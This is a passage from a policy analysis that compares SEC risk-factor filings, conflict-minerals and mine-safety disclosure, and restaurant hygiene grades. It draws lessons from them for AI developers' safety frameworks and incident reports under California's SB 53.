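Some developers also publish more than SB 53 requires. Kaplan's article included a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, a figure that companies rarely share. The chart was a response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's figures the month before. This is a small instance of the competitive disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom described, although so far it involves two companies and a measure of capability, not safety. Anthropic has also published figures on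 the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well staff can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Readers who had only the published report could not have checked that evidence, whatever their training.

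METR went further in the autumn, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The agreement also allowed METR to state whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know which findings they are taking on trust. They have much better reason to trust those findings than an unreviewed statement by the company. But Anthropic agreed to the assessment voluntarily, and SB 53 would not require a developer with worse news to report to do the same.

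## Company risk factors and the reviewers at the US securities regulator

Since 2005, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. Several hundred SEC staff read company filings and write back when they find something wrong. SB 53 gives no California official that job for AI safety frameworks, so the SEC's experience offers a rough idea of how much government reviewers would add.

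### What Item 1A requires

Every US public company files an annual report called a 10-K. In Item 1A, it must list its "risk factors", which the SEC's 2005 rule defined as the most significant factors that make the company or its shares speculative or risky. An airline might warn about fuel prices, and a drug maker about a trial that could fail. The SEC wants the text to be concise and tailored to the company. It does not require companies to estimate how likely a risk is or to reduce it.

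The SEC can punish companies that mislead investors, and shareholders can sue them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of what companies tell investors about AI, reports that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks small by comparison, so if companies still write boilerplate for the SEC, weak penalties cannot be the only reason.

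### Why general warnings protect a company better

Risk factors also help protect companies from shareholder lawsuits. Suppose a company predicts that its sales will grow by 10%, sales fall, and shareholders sue. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the company is protected by a "safe harbour" if it accompanied the prediction with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. The judge will then typically dismiss the claim early, without asking what the executives knew at the time. Congress did not define "meaningful", although the report accompanying the Act ruled out boilerplate.

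A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer boilerplate anyway. If a chip maker warns that a fire could close its factory and an earthquake closes it instead, the warning may not help in court. A warning that "events beyond our control could disrupt production" covers both. Investors learn almost nothing from it, but it protects the company against more kinds of bad luck. The list of warnings also tends to grow, because adding one has little downside and omitting one could leave the company unprotected.

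Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, tested whether judges and SEC staff reward long, boilerplate risk factors. For the 2018 working paper, they read court rulings from 2006 to 2015 and found 144 lawsuits in which the judge had decided whether the company's warnings were good enough. They then measured the risk factors in the 231 annual reports involved, using software to count names, places, dates and amounts as a gauge of specificity, and a separate measure to identify phrases common in the company's industry.

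Longer risk factor sections did better in court, and so did vaguer ones. The probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate was 7.6% lower for sections at the 75th percentile in length than for those at the 25th. For vagueness, the same comparison showed a 13.7% lower probability. One judge, dismissing a case against Motorola, noted approvingly that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved.

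The SEC's staff were also less likely to send a letter about risk factors to companies whose wording resembled their industry's, though the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity was only about 0.5%. Out of 33,725 annual observations of companies, 1,607 involved such a letter. In a sample of 200 letters, 57 contained a request to add a risk factor and only seven contained a request to remove one. The staff's most frequent complaint was a lack of specific detail, yet companies with vaguer text were no more likely to receive a letter.

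These are correlations, and companies that get sued are an unusual group. Longer sections might also be better in ways the researchers did not measure. But the results fit the incentives closely, and they show that a regulator can read disclosures and still not reward the kind it asks for.

### How much the text still tells investors

The typical 10-K grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018). Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied reports from 1996 to 2013 using software that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. The reports became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read over that period, and they contained more boilerplate and changed less from year to year. Three of the 150 topics the software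 identified, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all the extra length. Regulators complained about this text, but new requirements from the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards explained most of the growth.

The pandemic then gave thousands of companies a new risk to describe at the same time. Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard tracked what 3,000 companies wrote about it from January 2020 to the end of 2023. The SEC was reviewing filings throughout that period, but they still found "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures, as the law firm Allen Matkins reports in *Boilerplate Risk Factors*.

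Risk factors have some value. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, compared companies' risk factors with their circumstances before the reports came out. Riskier companies wrote more, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also appeared to reassess a company's riskiness in response. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared the years when companies wrote warnings voluntarily, to earn the safe harbour, with the years after the SEC made them compulsory. Companies with little fear of lawsuits had written poorer warnings when these were voluntary, and they largely caught up under the mandate. This is good evidence that mandatory disclosure can improve the warnings of companies that would otherwise write poor ones.

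Specific risk factors are more useful to readers than general ones. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) introduced the measure of names, dates and amounts that Cazier and colleagues later used. It found that when a 10-K's risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the filing and analysts were better able to assess the company's underlying risk. Companies with more valuable secrets to protect were less specific. AI developers also cite trade secrets as a reason to disclose less. This concern is probably sincere in both industries, but readers still get less information.

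Other researchers have found much less information in the text. Bao and Datta (2014) sorted risk factors into 30 types and found that 22 had no association with how risky investors thought a company was, as measured by movements in its share price. Investors may have already known about some of those risks, so the text could be accurate and still not affect the share price.

Investors do overlook useful information, however. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared companies' quarterly and annual reports with their earlier ones, using public filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to do worse afterwards, with lower profits and more bankruptcies. Their share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but drifted down over the following months. An investor who bet against these companies and bought those that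 kept their wording the same could have earned a risk-adjusted return of up to 1.88% a month.

Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, studied the updates companies make to their risk factors between annual reports. Companies that published updates had worse returns later, so investors had underreacted at first. The effect came mainly from important updates that gave little detail about how the risk would affect the business, and professional analysts missed their significance too. In Milgrom's model, a buyer treats a vague statement as bad news. These readers did not treat vague updates that way, even with money at stake, so a company with bad news can gain from being vague.

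### Whether review makes the text more specific

Since 2002, Congress has required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. It introduced the rule after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose latest annual reports SEC staff had failed to review. The Division of Corporation Finance carries out the reviews. Do and Zhang (2017), in *Styles of regulators*, describe eleven offices in the division, organised by industry, with 25 to 35 professionals each. One staff member examines a filing and drafts comments, and a second reads both to keep reviews consistent across the division. A review may cover the whole report, only the accounts and related discussion, or a few selected items.

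If something is unclear or seems to break the rules, the staff send the company a comment letter, in which they can ask for an explanation, a correction to the current report or better disclosure in the next one. The company normally has ten days to answer, and the exchange continues until the staff are satisfied, which took 69 days on average in Do and Zhang's sample. The SEC later publishes the correspondence, with some exceptions for confidential replies. The staff never certify that a company's risk factors are adequate, so a company that hears nothing cannot tell whether the staff found no problem with its risk factors or did not review them.

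Because the SEC publishes its comment letters, companies can learn from letters sent to others. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that had received no letter changed their risk factors more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also wrote more about their own circumstances. Brown and colleagues measured this by removing language common to the industry or to companies in general and counting what remained. The companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive a letter about their risk factors.

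This is the best evidence that official review reduces boilerplate, but the event that leads the SEC to question an industry leader, such as a new technology or a wave of lawsuits, might also lead the leader's rivals to rewrite their risk factors. Such an event would more easily explain why the rivals changed their text than why they added company-specific detail. The finding is also in some tension with Cazier and colleagues, who found that companies benefited from sounding like the rest of their industry. A company can do both by copying its rivals' headings and standard warnings and adding a few facts of its own.

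The evidence that comment letters lengthen companies' risk disclosures is stronger than the evidence that they improve them. In *The effect of a risk Securities Exchange Commission comment letter*, Papa, Rossi and colleagues (2024) compared 208 companies that received letters about their risk factors between 2012 and 2016 with 197 similar companies that did not. They compared the changes in each group over the same period to remove trends common to both. The letters increased the length of Item 1A, the risk factor section, by about 10%. Analysts' earnings forecasts also became slightly more accurate, with errors falling by 1%, but the improvement was no greater for companies that added more text. Papa and colleagues suspect that the new text was too generic to help. They counted words but did not measure specificity, so the study does not show whether the letters made the warnings more precise.

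The SEC has had even less success with rules about format. In 2020 it told companies to group their risk factors under headings, put generic ones at the end, and add a summary of no more than two pages if the section ran to over 15. Anyone can check whether a section exceeds 15 pages. But many companies just above that length, with a combined market value of more than $2.6 trillion, cut their text to avoid writing the summary, as Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) told the SEC in their *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K*. Most companies that did write a summary copied their existing subheadings, and the researchers found no sign that investors benefited. The average number of risk factors at the largest companies rose from just under 31 to 31.5, and their new headings were often "very generic", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies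 View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

Review seems to make some companies' risk factors slightly more specific, particularly when the staff publicly criticise a prominent company. It did not stop boilerplate from increasing across the market. That is a modest effect for a large staff, but risk factors are a small part of their work. They accounted for only 2.4% of the topics in the letters that Do and Zhang studied, so these results are weak evidence of what a more determined effort would achieve.

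### What kind of expertise the reviewers use

Almost all the reviewers are accountants or lawyers, but they read the risk factors of drug companies and chip makers. For many purposes, they don't need training in pharmacology or engineering. Without it, they can still notice that a warning about "reliance on suppliers" would fit any manufacturer, or ask whether the company depends on a single factory. A reviewer who reads dozens of filings from one industry also learns what its companies usually disclose, which makes omissions easier to spot. That familiarity may also explain why text that resembles other companies' filings attracts less attention.

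SEC staff have had some success in getting companies to disclose more about technical subjects. Calderon and Gao (2022) found that companies wrote longer and clearer accounts of their cybersecurity risks in the year after a comment letter. Cong, Li and colleagues, in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, found that companies said more about climate risks after the SEC wrote to them about the subject in 2021 and 2022. The response was stronger among companies more exposed to climate change and among those whose share price fell when the SEC published the letter. These findings do not establish that the new statements were correct, because a lawyer can get a company to describe its flood defences without knowing whether they will work.

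Specialist knowledge matters more when reviewers look for errors. Do and Zhang found that letters from qualified accountants concentrated more on accounting, and that the companies these accountants reviewed went on to file accounts with fewer signs of misstatement. A later version of *Styles of Regulators* links these reviewers to fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. Pan (2023) found in *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Quality* that when the SEC moves an industry to a different office, the new review teams include more accountants and send more letters, and the companies' reporting improves. Because scrutiny and expertise increase together, Pan's result cannot separate their effects.

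Even the SEC's accountants miss most of the accounting errors that companies later correct. *Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021) found that when the SEC sent a letter, its reviewers detected an error that led to a restatement in 4.6% of cases. Companies eventually restated their accounts for 13.6% of the periods under review. The reviewers work mainly from the company's filing and its answers, while an auditor can inspect its books. Kubic (2017) also cautions that nobody knows the ideal detection rate, given the staff's other work. AI safety lacks the settled rules and large trained profession that accounting has, so an expert reading a safety framework would presumably miss more.

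Reviewers also have limited attention. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) studied letters that asked companies about their dealings with countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Reviewers who raised this subject were more likely to miss an accounting error. Questions about other risk factors had no such effect, which suggests that asking a company to clarify an ordinary risk takes little attention away from the rest of the review.

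Hiring expert reviewers from industry can also weaken oversight. A study of the careers of more than 250 SEC staff accountants found that they were less likely to flag errors at companies audited by their former firms, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. An agency hiring experts on frontier AI models would recruit from a much smaller group of employers, several of which it would be overseeing.

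### What carries over to AI safety frameworks

California could copy the basic comment letter without hiring machine-learning researchers. When xAI replaced a numerical limit with criteria "incorporating a margin of security", a lawyer could have asked how large the margin was, and could also have asked Google DeepMind who decides whether an update to a safety case is "necessary". Only about a dozen frameworks have been published, so a few people could review all of them every year, which the SEC cannot do for listed companies. If the state published its letters, other developers would see which answers it had rejected. But companies take SEC letters seriously because they know the agency can sue them for misleading investors, whereas a Californian official could ask for a clearer threshold but not require one.

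The two laws also push companies towards vagueness in different ways. Listed companies can protect themselves by adding warnings, whereas AI developers take on more liability with each promise they make. Word counts would therefore be a poor way to compare disclosures under the two laws. SB 53 does have one advantage, which is that it requires large developers to address catastrophic risk. Securities law imposes no clear duty to disclose the risk of a catastrophe, as Langevoort (2019) explains in *Disasters and Disclosures*. Courts generally find fraud only if the company has already said enough to put that kind of risk "in play", so a company may be safer saying nothing.

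Investors have a financial reason to read 10-Ks, and they pay analysts to help, but they still miss important changes. We should therefore expect less of unpaid readers of safety frameworks. An AI developer's shareholders also have less reason than the public to worry about a catastrophe, because they can lose no more than they invested, while most of the people who might be killed or injured own no shares in the company.

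Companies' later results also help show whether they understated their risks. Sales fall, borrowers default and accounts need correcting often enough that researchers can compare thousands of warnings with what followed. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose twelve AI developers each claim that their models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true figure is 1 in 100. If the risks are independent, there is a 30% chance that all twelve will go ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 89% if their claims were true. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the developers had been honest. Smaller failures are more useful because outsiders can check them against the developer's claims soon after a model's release, for example when users get past its safeguards within days.

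## Conflict minerals and mine safety: two disclosure duties in one law

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, written mainly to reform Wall Street, gave the SEC two disclosure duties to administer that had little to do with its usual work. Section 1502 made listed companies report whether their products contained minerals that might fund war in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo, and section 1503 made mine owners report their safety violations. Mary Jo White, who then chaired the SEC, called their aims "compelling objectives" but argued that both duties went beyond the agency's job of getting investors the information they need, according to *Mary Jo White Blasts Dodd-Frank Disclosure Requirements* (Today's General Counsel, 2013).

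The SEC's lawyers and accountants were not experts in mine ventilation or Congolese militias. Federal inspectors already visited American mines several times a year, but no US agency traced the metal in phones to its source. Comparing the two duties gives a rough idea of what expert checking adds, although they also differ in other ways.

### How a company files a conflict minerals report

The law covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in eastern Congo profit from all four, for example by taxing miners, and Congress hoped that public reporting would help cut off the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had to review the results. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of its 17 reports on the subject, sets out the steps that companies have followed since 2014:

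1. The company works out whether any product it makes, or pays others to make, needs one of the four minerals.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable" inquiry into which country the minerals came from, usually by surveying its suppliers. The rule asks for good faith but does not prescribe a method.
3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate their source and whether they benefited armed groups. It then files a separate report on what it did.

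The SEC's original rule also made companies identify products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014 an appeals court held that this violated the First Amendment. The SEC's staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and needed an outside audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the third step. Relief from enforcement was still in effect in May 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

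The 2014 guidance discouraged manufacturers that had traced all their minerals from labelling their products conflict-free, because those that did had to pay for an audit. None of the 100 filings from 2023 that GAO sampled used the label, and only seven of that year's 1,017 filers submitted an audit. Those audits checked only whether the company's process followed a recognised framework and matched its description, not whether its minerals had funded armed groups.

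Companies also had little to fear from reporting bad news, because the law sets no penalty for buying minerals that fund a war (Kavanagh, *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*).

### What companies could say about their minerals

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every conflict minerals report that more than 1,300 companies had filed. About 80% of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1% could certify beyond reasonable doubt that their minerals were conflict-free. Companies did no better in their second year of reporting. The share that could not determine the source was 77% in 2014 and 79% in 2015, according to *Conflict minerals and firms’ ignorance over their supply chains* (The Journalist's Resource).

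Most companies blamed the size and complexity of their supply chains, and the data support this explanation. Companies with subsidiaries in many countries were 29% less likely to have reason to believe that their products were conflict-free. Spending more on the investigation made no statistically significant difference. Kim and Davis concluded that companies could not get reliable information about suppliers three or more steps away, and so were not hiding what they knew. But foreign-based companies were about 22% less likely to admit that they could not verify their sources, which suggests that companies also differed in how candid they were.

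GAO (2016) estimated that, in 2015 filings, 67% of companies that investigated further could not confirm the source of their minerals. The estimate was 53% in 2022 and 62% in 2023. Given the sample sizes, each estimate could be off by up to 10 percentage points, so they show no clear improvement after 2015.

Companies were even less able to determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, the question Congress cared about most. In 2015, about 97% of the companies in the sample that investigated could not tell. By 2023, 15% could, and all of those reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups.

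It would be unfair here to assume the worst of a company that says it does not know, as Milgrom's buyers do, because most honest companies don't know either. A company that suspects the truth is bad can therefore give the same answer and escape notice.

Outsiders could still judge how hard companies had tried. Amnesty International's *Digging for Transparency*, written with the campaign group Global Witness, examined 100 early reports and found that nearly 80% of the companies had failed to check and disclose adequately. Amnesty International reported that around 85% had not contacted the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals. This was a serious omission because relatively few smelters process these minerals worldwide, which makes them the easiest place to trace the ore's origin. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, found strong investigative measures in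 only about 7% of the 2014 reports.

Companies' efforts seem to have improved since then. By 2023, an estimated 79% of filers used data from programmes that audit smelters and refiners. The legal duty also made some companies more careful about their claims. Intel advertised its commitment to conflict-free minerals, and one advocacy group praised it as the only company of 155 with a conflict-free product line. But The Journalist's Resource notes that Intel acknowledged in its 2016 filing that it could not certify some of its microprocessors and solid-state drives.

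### What happened in Congo

GAO compared violence in the parts of eastern Congo that the law was most likely to affect with violence in less affected areas, before and after Congress passed the law in July 2010. Using data up to 2022, it found no evidence that the law had reduced violence. In affected territories with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose by 43% to 95% of its earlier average. In neighboring countries, the law probably had no effect.

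Disclosure may have moved the fighting to gold mines. Buyers could trace tantalum, tin and tungsten more easily than gold, so armed groups had reason to leave the mines for those three metals and compete for gold. Jeffrey Bloem, whose 2023 study GAO cites, found that the law also cut the number of workers at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that some of the miners who lost their income joined armed groups.

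But these studies cannot easily isolate the effect of disclosure. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and GAO counted those provinces among the most affected areas, so some of the damage may have come from the ban. The SEC objected that GAO had blamed the SEC rule for the effects of the wider law and had inferred causes too freely. GAO adjusted its model, but the findings barely changed.

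A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues, which GAO also cites, bears more directly on the filings because it covers the period after they began in 2014. Conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tantalum, tin and tungsten sites, and more likely in those with an average number of gold sites. This suggests that even vague reports can change what companies and their suppliers do. But changed conduct alone does not make a disclosure law a success, since people living near the gold mines were worse off.

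### What changed when mine owners reported to investors

The mine safety duty is simpler. A listed company that operates a mine in the United States must include its safety violations, proposed fines and mining deaths in its quarterly and annual reports. If it receives an imminent danger order, a type of shutdown order, it has four business days to file a separate report naming the mine (SEC 2011).

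Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, not the company, decide whether a mine has broken a safety rule. They must visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). They issue citations for violations, and the agency imposes fines. The agency also lists every US mine's inspections, violations and accidents on its website, so section 1503 gave the public almost no new information.

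*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this duplication to measure the effect of repeating public facts somewhere more prominent. It compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Both groups had the same inspectors and the same public database, but only owners in the first group had to repeat their mines' safety records to investors. If safety citations had fallen by 11% in the first group and stayed level in the second, the researchers would attribute the 11% drop to the new filings.

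Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by 0.9%.

Each measure has a weakness, but together they are persuasive. Inspectors might have become more lenient towards listed companies, but that would reduce citations, not injuries. Mine operators could have under-reported injuries, since they report these themselves, but the SEC's rule requires companies to disclose deaths and not lesser injuries, so hiding lesser injuries would not have improved a company's filing. The loss of productivity would be expected if miners were spending more time on precautions.

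Pressure from investors is the most likely reason for the change. When a company reported a safety citation in an SEC filing and on the mine agency's website, the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the citation appeared only on the website. For a company worth $1 billion, that is an extra loss of $14 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed a report about the order, and funds devoted to socially responsible investing reacted particularly strongly.

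### Whether inspection explains the difference

Inspectors visited both groups of mines, so the study measured what publicity added to inspection. It cannot show whether the success of mine safety disclosure depended on inspection. To learn what publicity achieves alone, researchers would need mines that reported their own violations and were never inspected. Inspection probably helped by making the numbers credible, since investors knew that the company had not chosen them.

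Perhaps investors responded because they could count and compare citations, whereas a conflict minerals report mostly describes a process. But there were citations to count only because inspectors had gone into the mines and judged their condition against written standards. The best numbers in conflict minerals reports also depend on outside auditors. An estimated 42% of companies in 2023 reported the number or share of their smelters that met the standards of an industry audit programme.

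A more serious rival explanation is that a mine operator is directly responsible for the hazards it discloses. It can repair a dangerous roof itself, whereas a phone maker that discovers a suspect smelter has to put pressure on it through several other companies or find a new supplier, which can be slow and expensive. Even with perfect information, we should expect disclosure to improve the mine sooner than the supply chain.

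The difficulty of tracing minerals probably matters most, and comparing gold with the other three minerals helps test this. The same rule and the same inexpert regulator covered tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, so the SEC's lack of expertise cannot explain why violence fell around some mines and rose around others. Tantalum, tin and tungsten leave the mine with rock that can help identify their origin, and workers can seal them in tagged bags, whereas gold is easy to melt and smuggle. The comparison is imperfect because tagging schemes also brought more checkers to the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, and because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets that the rule does not cover.

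Expert staff at the SEC could have challenged companies that had not contacted a single smelter, perhaps through the comment letters they already send about risk factors, but they could not have told a company where its tin came from. Someone would have had to check that in Congo, which has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals. Official teams visited only about two-thirds of the small-scale sites between 2017 and 2021. Private schemes have failed too. In 2022 Global Witness reported that the most widely used one had let minerals from mines occupied by armed groups be tagged as coming from approved mines.

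In 2016 GAO recommended that the US Commerce Department acquire the knowledge and skills to assess the accuracy of conflict minerals audits. The department had not done so by February 2023, though there were few audits to assess.

The lack of inspection therefore explains only part of the failure on conflict minerals. The mine safety result is more encouraging for a state like California, because disclosure in SEC filings made mines safer even though the SEC had no expertise in mining. The agency that receives a disclosure does not need its own specialists if specialists elsewhere have already established the facts.

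### Which duty the AI documents resemble

| | Conflict minerals report | Mine safety filing | AI safety framework | AI incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | An inquiry the company designed | Violations, fines and deaths | A process the developer designed | One event |
| Who establishes the facts | The company, from suppliers' answers | Mostly government inspectors | The developer | The developer |
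| Can investors and the public read it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except redactions | No |

A safety framework is most like a conflict minerals report. In both, the company chooses and describes its own method, and can follow it without finding out whether it is funding a militia or building a dangerous model. The developer has less excuse for not knowing, because it has the model in its own data centres and can test it whenever it likes, while the manufacturer depends on answers from companies it has never dealt with. Some uncertainty about AI models will remain because the science is immature, but a developer that reports it "could not determine" a risk should at least be able to list the tests it ran.

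An incident report under SB 53 is more like the filing that follows an imminent danger order, since both concern a specific event and have a short deadline. But an inspector issues the danger order, so the mining company cannot decide for itself that nothing reportable happened. An AI developer has to discover the incident and then decide whether it fits one of the law's four categories. Investors also learn within days which mining company received the order, whereas incident reports to Cal OES are confidential. These reports may help officials respond to an emergency, but they cannot produce the investor pressure that seems to have made mines safer.

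## Consumer disclosures, from contract terms to restaurant grades

Investors who read about a dangerous mine had money at stake, but most disclosure laws address people with less reason to pay attention, such as shoppers installing software or patients signing consent forms. Critics are largely right that consumers don't read long documents. Even so, disclosure laws seem to have changed how some water suppliers and restaurants behave, and the reasons matter for a law like SB 53.

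### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) criticizes a specific technique, in which a lawmaker requires an experienced party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give an inexperienced one a standard package of information so that the inexperienced one will choose better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, both law professors, accept that information can help people, but they deny that this technique reliably does, because lawmakers, companies and consumers would all have to do difficult things well. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the book they later wrote together, concludes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

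They first claim that people do not read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested this on software licences, the contracts that buyers accept when they install a program. They tracked the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month and recorded which pages shoppers opened on the sites of 66 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence for at least a second. The rate was the same in the final version of the study, which covered 90 companies. Those who opened a licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it, according to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. In that time they could read fewer than 150 words of a text that averaged more than 2,000.

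Some economists had argued that a few careful readers could protect everyone else. If a seller cannot tell who reads the contract, it has to offer everyone decent terms to keep the readers' business. But this only works if there are enough readers. Suppose 1,000 people want a program, the company makes $50 on each sale, and fairer terms would cost it $2 per customer, or $2,000 in total. If only two people read the contract and both walk away, the company loses $100, so it keeps the bad terms. Fairer terms would make it more money only if more than 40 customers would otherwise read the contract and leave. Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for customer support and concluded that sellers would find it cheaper to lose every reader than to offer support. This would probably still be true with ten times as many readers.

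Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that people who receive the information often cannot use it. In a study they cite, researchers wrote to patients to explain how health insurers paid their doctors, then telephoned to repeat the information and quiz them. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions. The warning American police give suspects about their rights averages only 96 words, yet 78% to 96% of suspects waive those rights.

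Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway, because disclosure costs the government almost nothing and lets them respond to a scandal without telling companies what to sell. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders state their interest rates and fees, passed the Senate 92 to 0. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can always conclude that the form needs improving. Legislators also consider each form separately, so they don't have to account for the total number of forms. Shen and colleagues put the number of disclosure forms in federal home loans at 50.

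There is very good evidence that consumers ignore or misunderstand long documents. Disclosure laws may still work, because a company might change its behaviour before any customer reads the documents. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that the right test of a disclosure depends on its aim. Roughly, a static disclosure helps people choose among existing products, while a dynamic one gives sellers a reason to improve them. Quizzing patients on what a disclosure said is therefore a fair test only if the disclosure is static.

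### Disclosure as part of a routine

In *Full Disclosure*, the best-known defence of disclosure, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They still think disclosure can work if it is accurate, stays ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes, and focuses on what ordinary people need.

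Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) explain in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that disclosure works only if the information becomes "embedded" in its users' everyday decisions and then in those of the companies that disclose it. For example, some diners see a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant's window while choosing where to eat, and go elsewhere. The owner notices the lost business and cleans the kitchen. A software licence fails at the first step because reading it is not part of how people shop for software.

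Restaurant grades were the model case for this theory. They also show how hard it is to prove that a disclosure made anyone safer.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

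Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores with confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in 5% more than it would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Some cities in the county left display optional for several months, and scores there improved almost as much. Grossman and Milgrom's models predict this when customers can trust the claim, although the restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory.

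Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check which it was. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After adjusting for other differences, including the trend in digestive illnesses unrelated to food, they estimated that the grade cards had cut these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators elsewhere noticed the illness finding, which came up in 61% of the debates that *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified.

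Ho and colleagues found a different explanation for the fall. Contaminated eggs had caused one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly in Southern California, and the outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced the grades. Salmonella cases fell just as far in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Los Angeles County, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
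|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, yet the result was an "effect" as large as the one in Los Angeles. The model also relied on food-related and other digestive illnesses following the same trend outside Los Angeles, when they were moving in opposite directions. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect was close to zero. The corrected model still showed a smaller fall when they compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once they included campylobacter,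 the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

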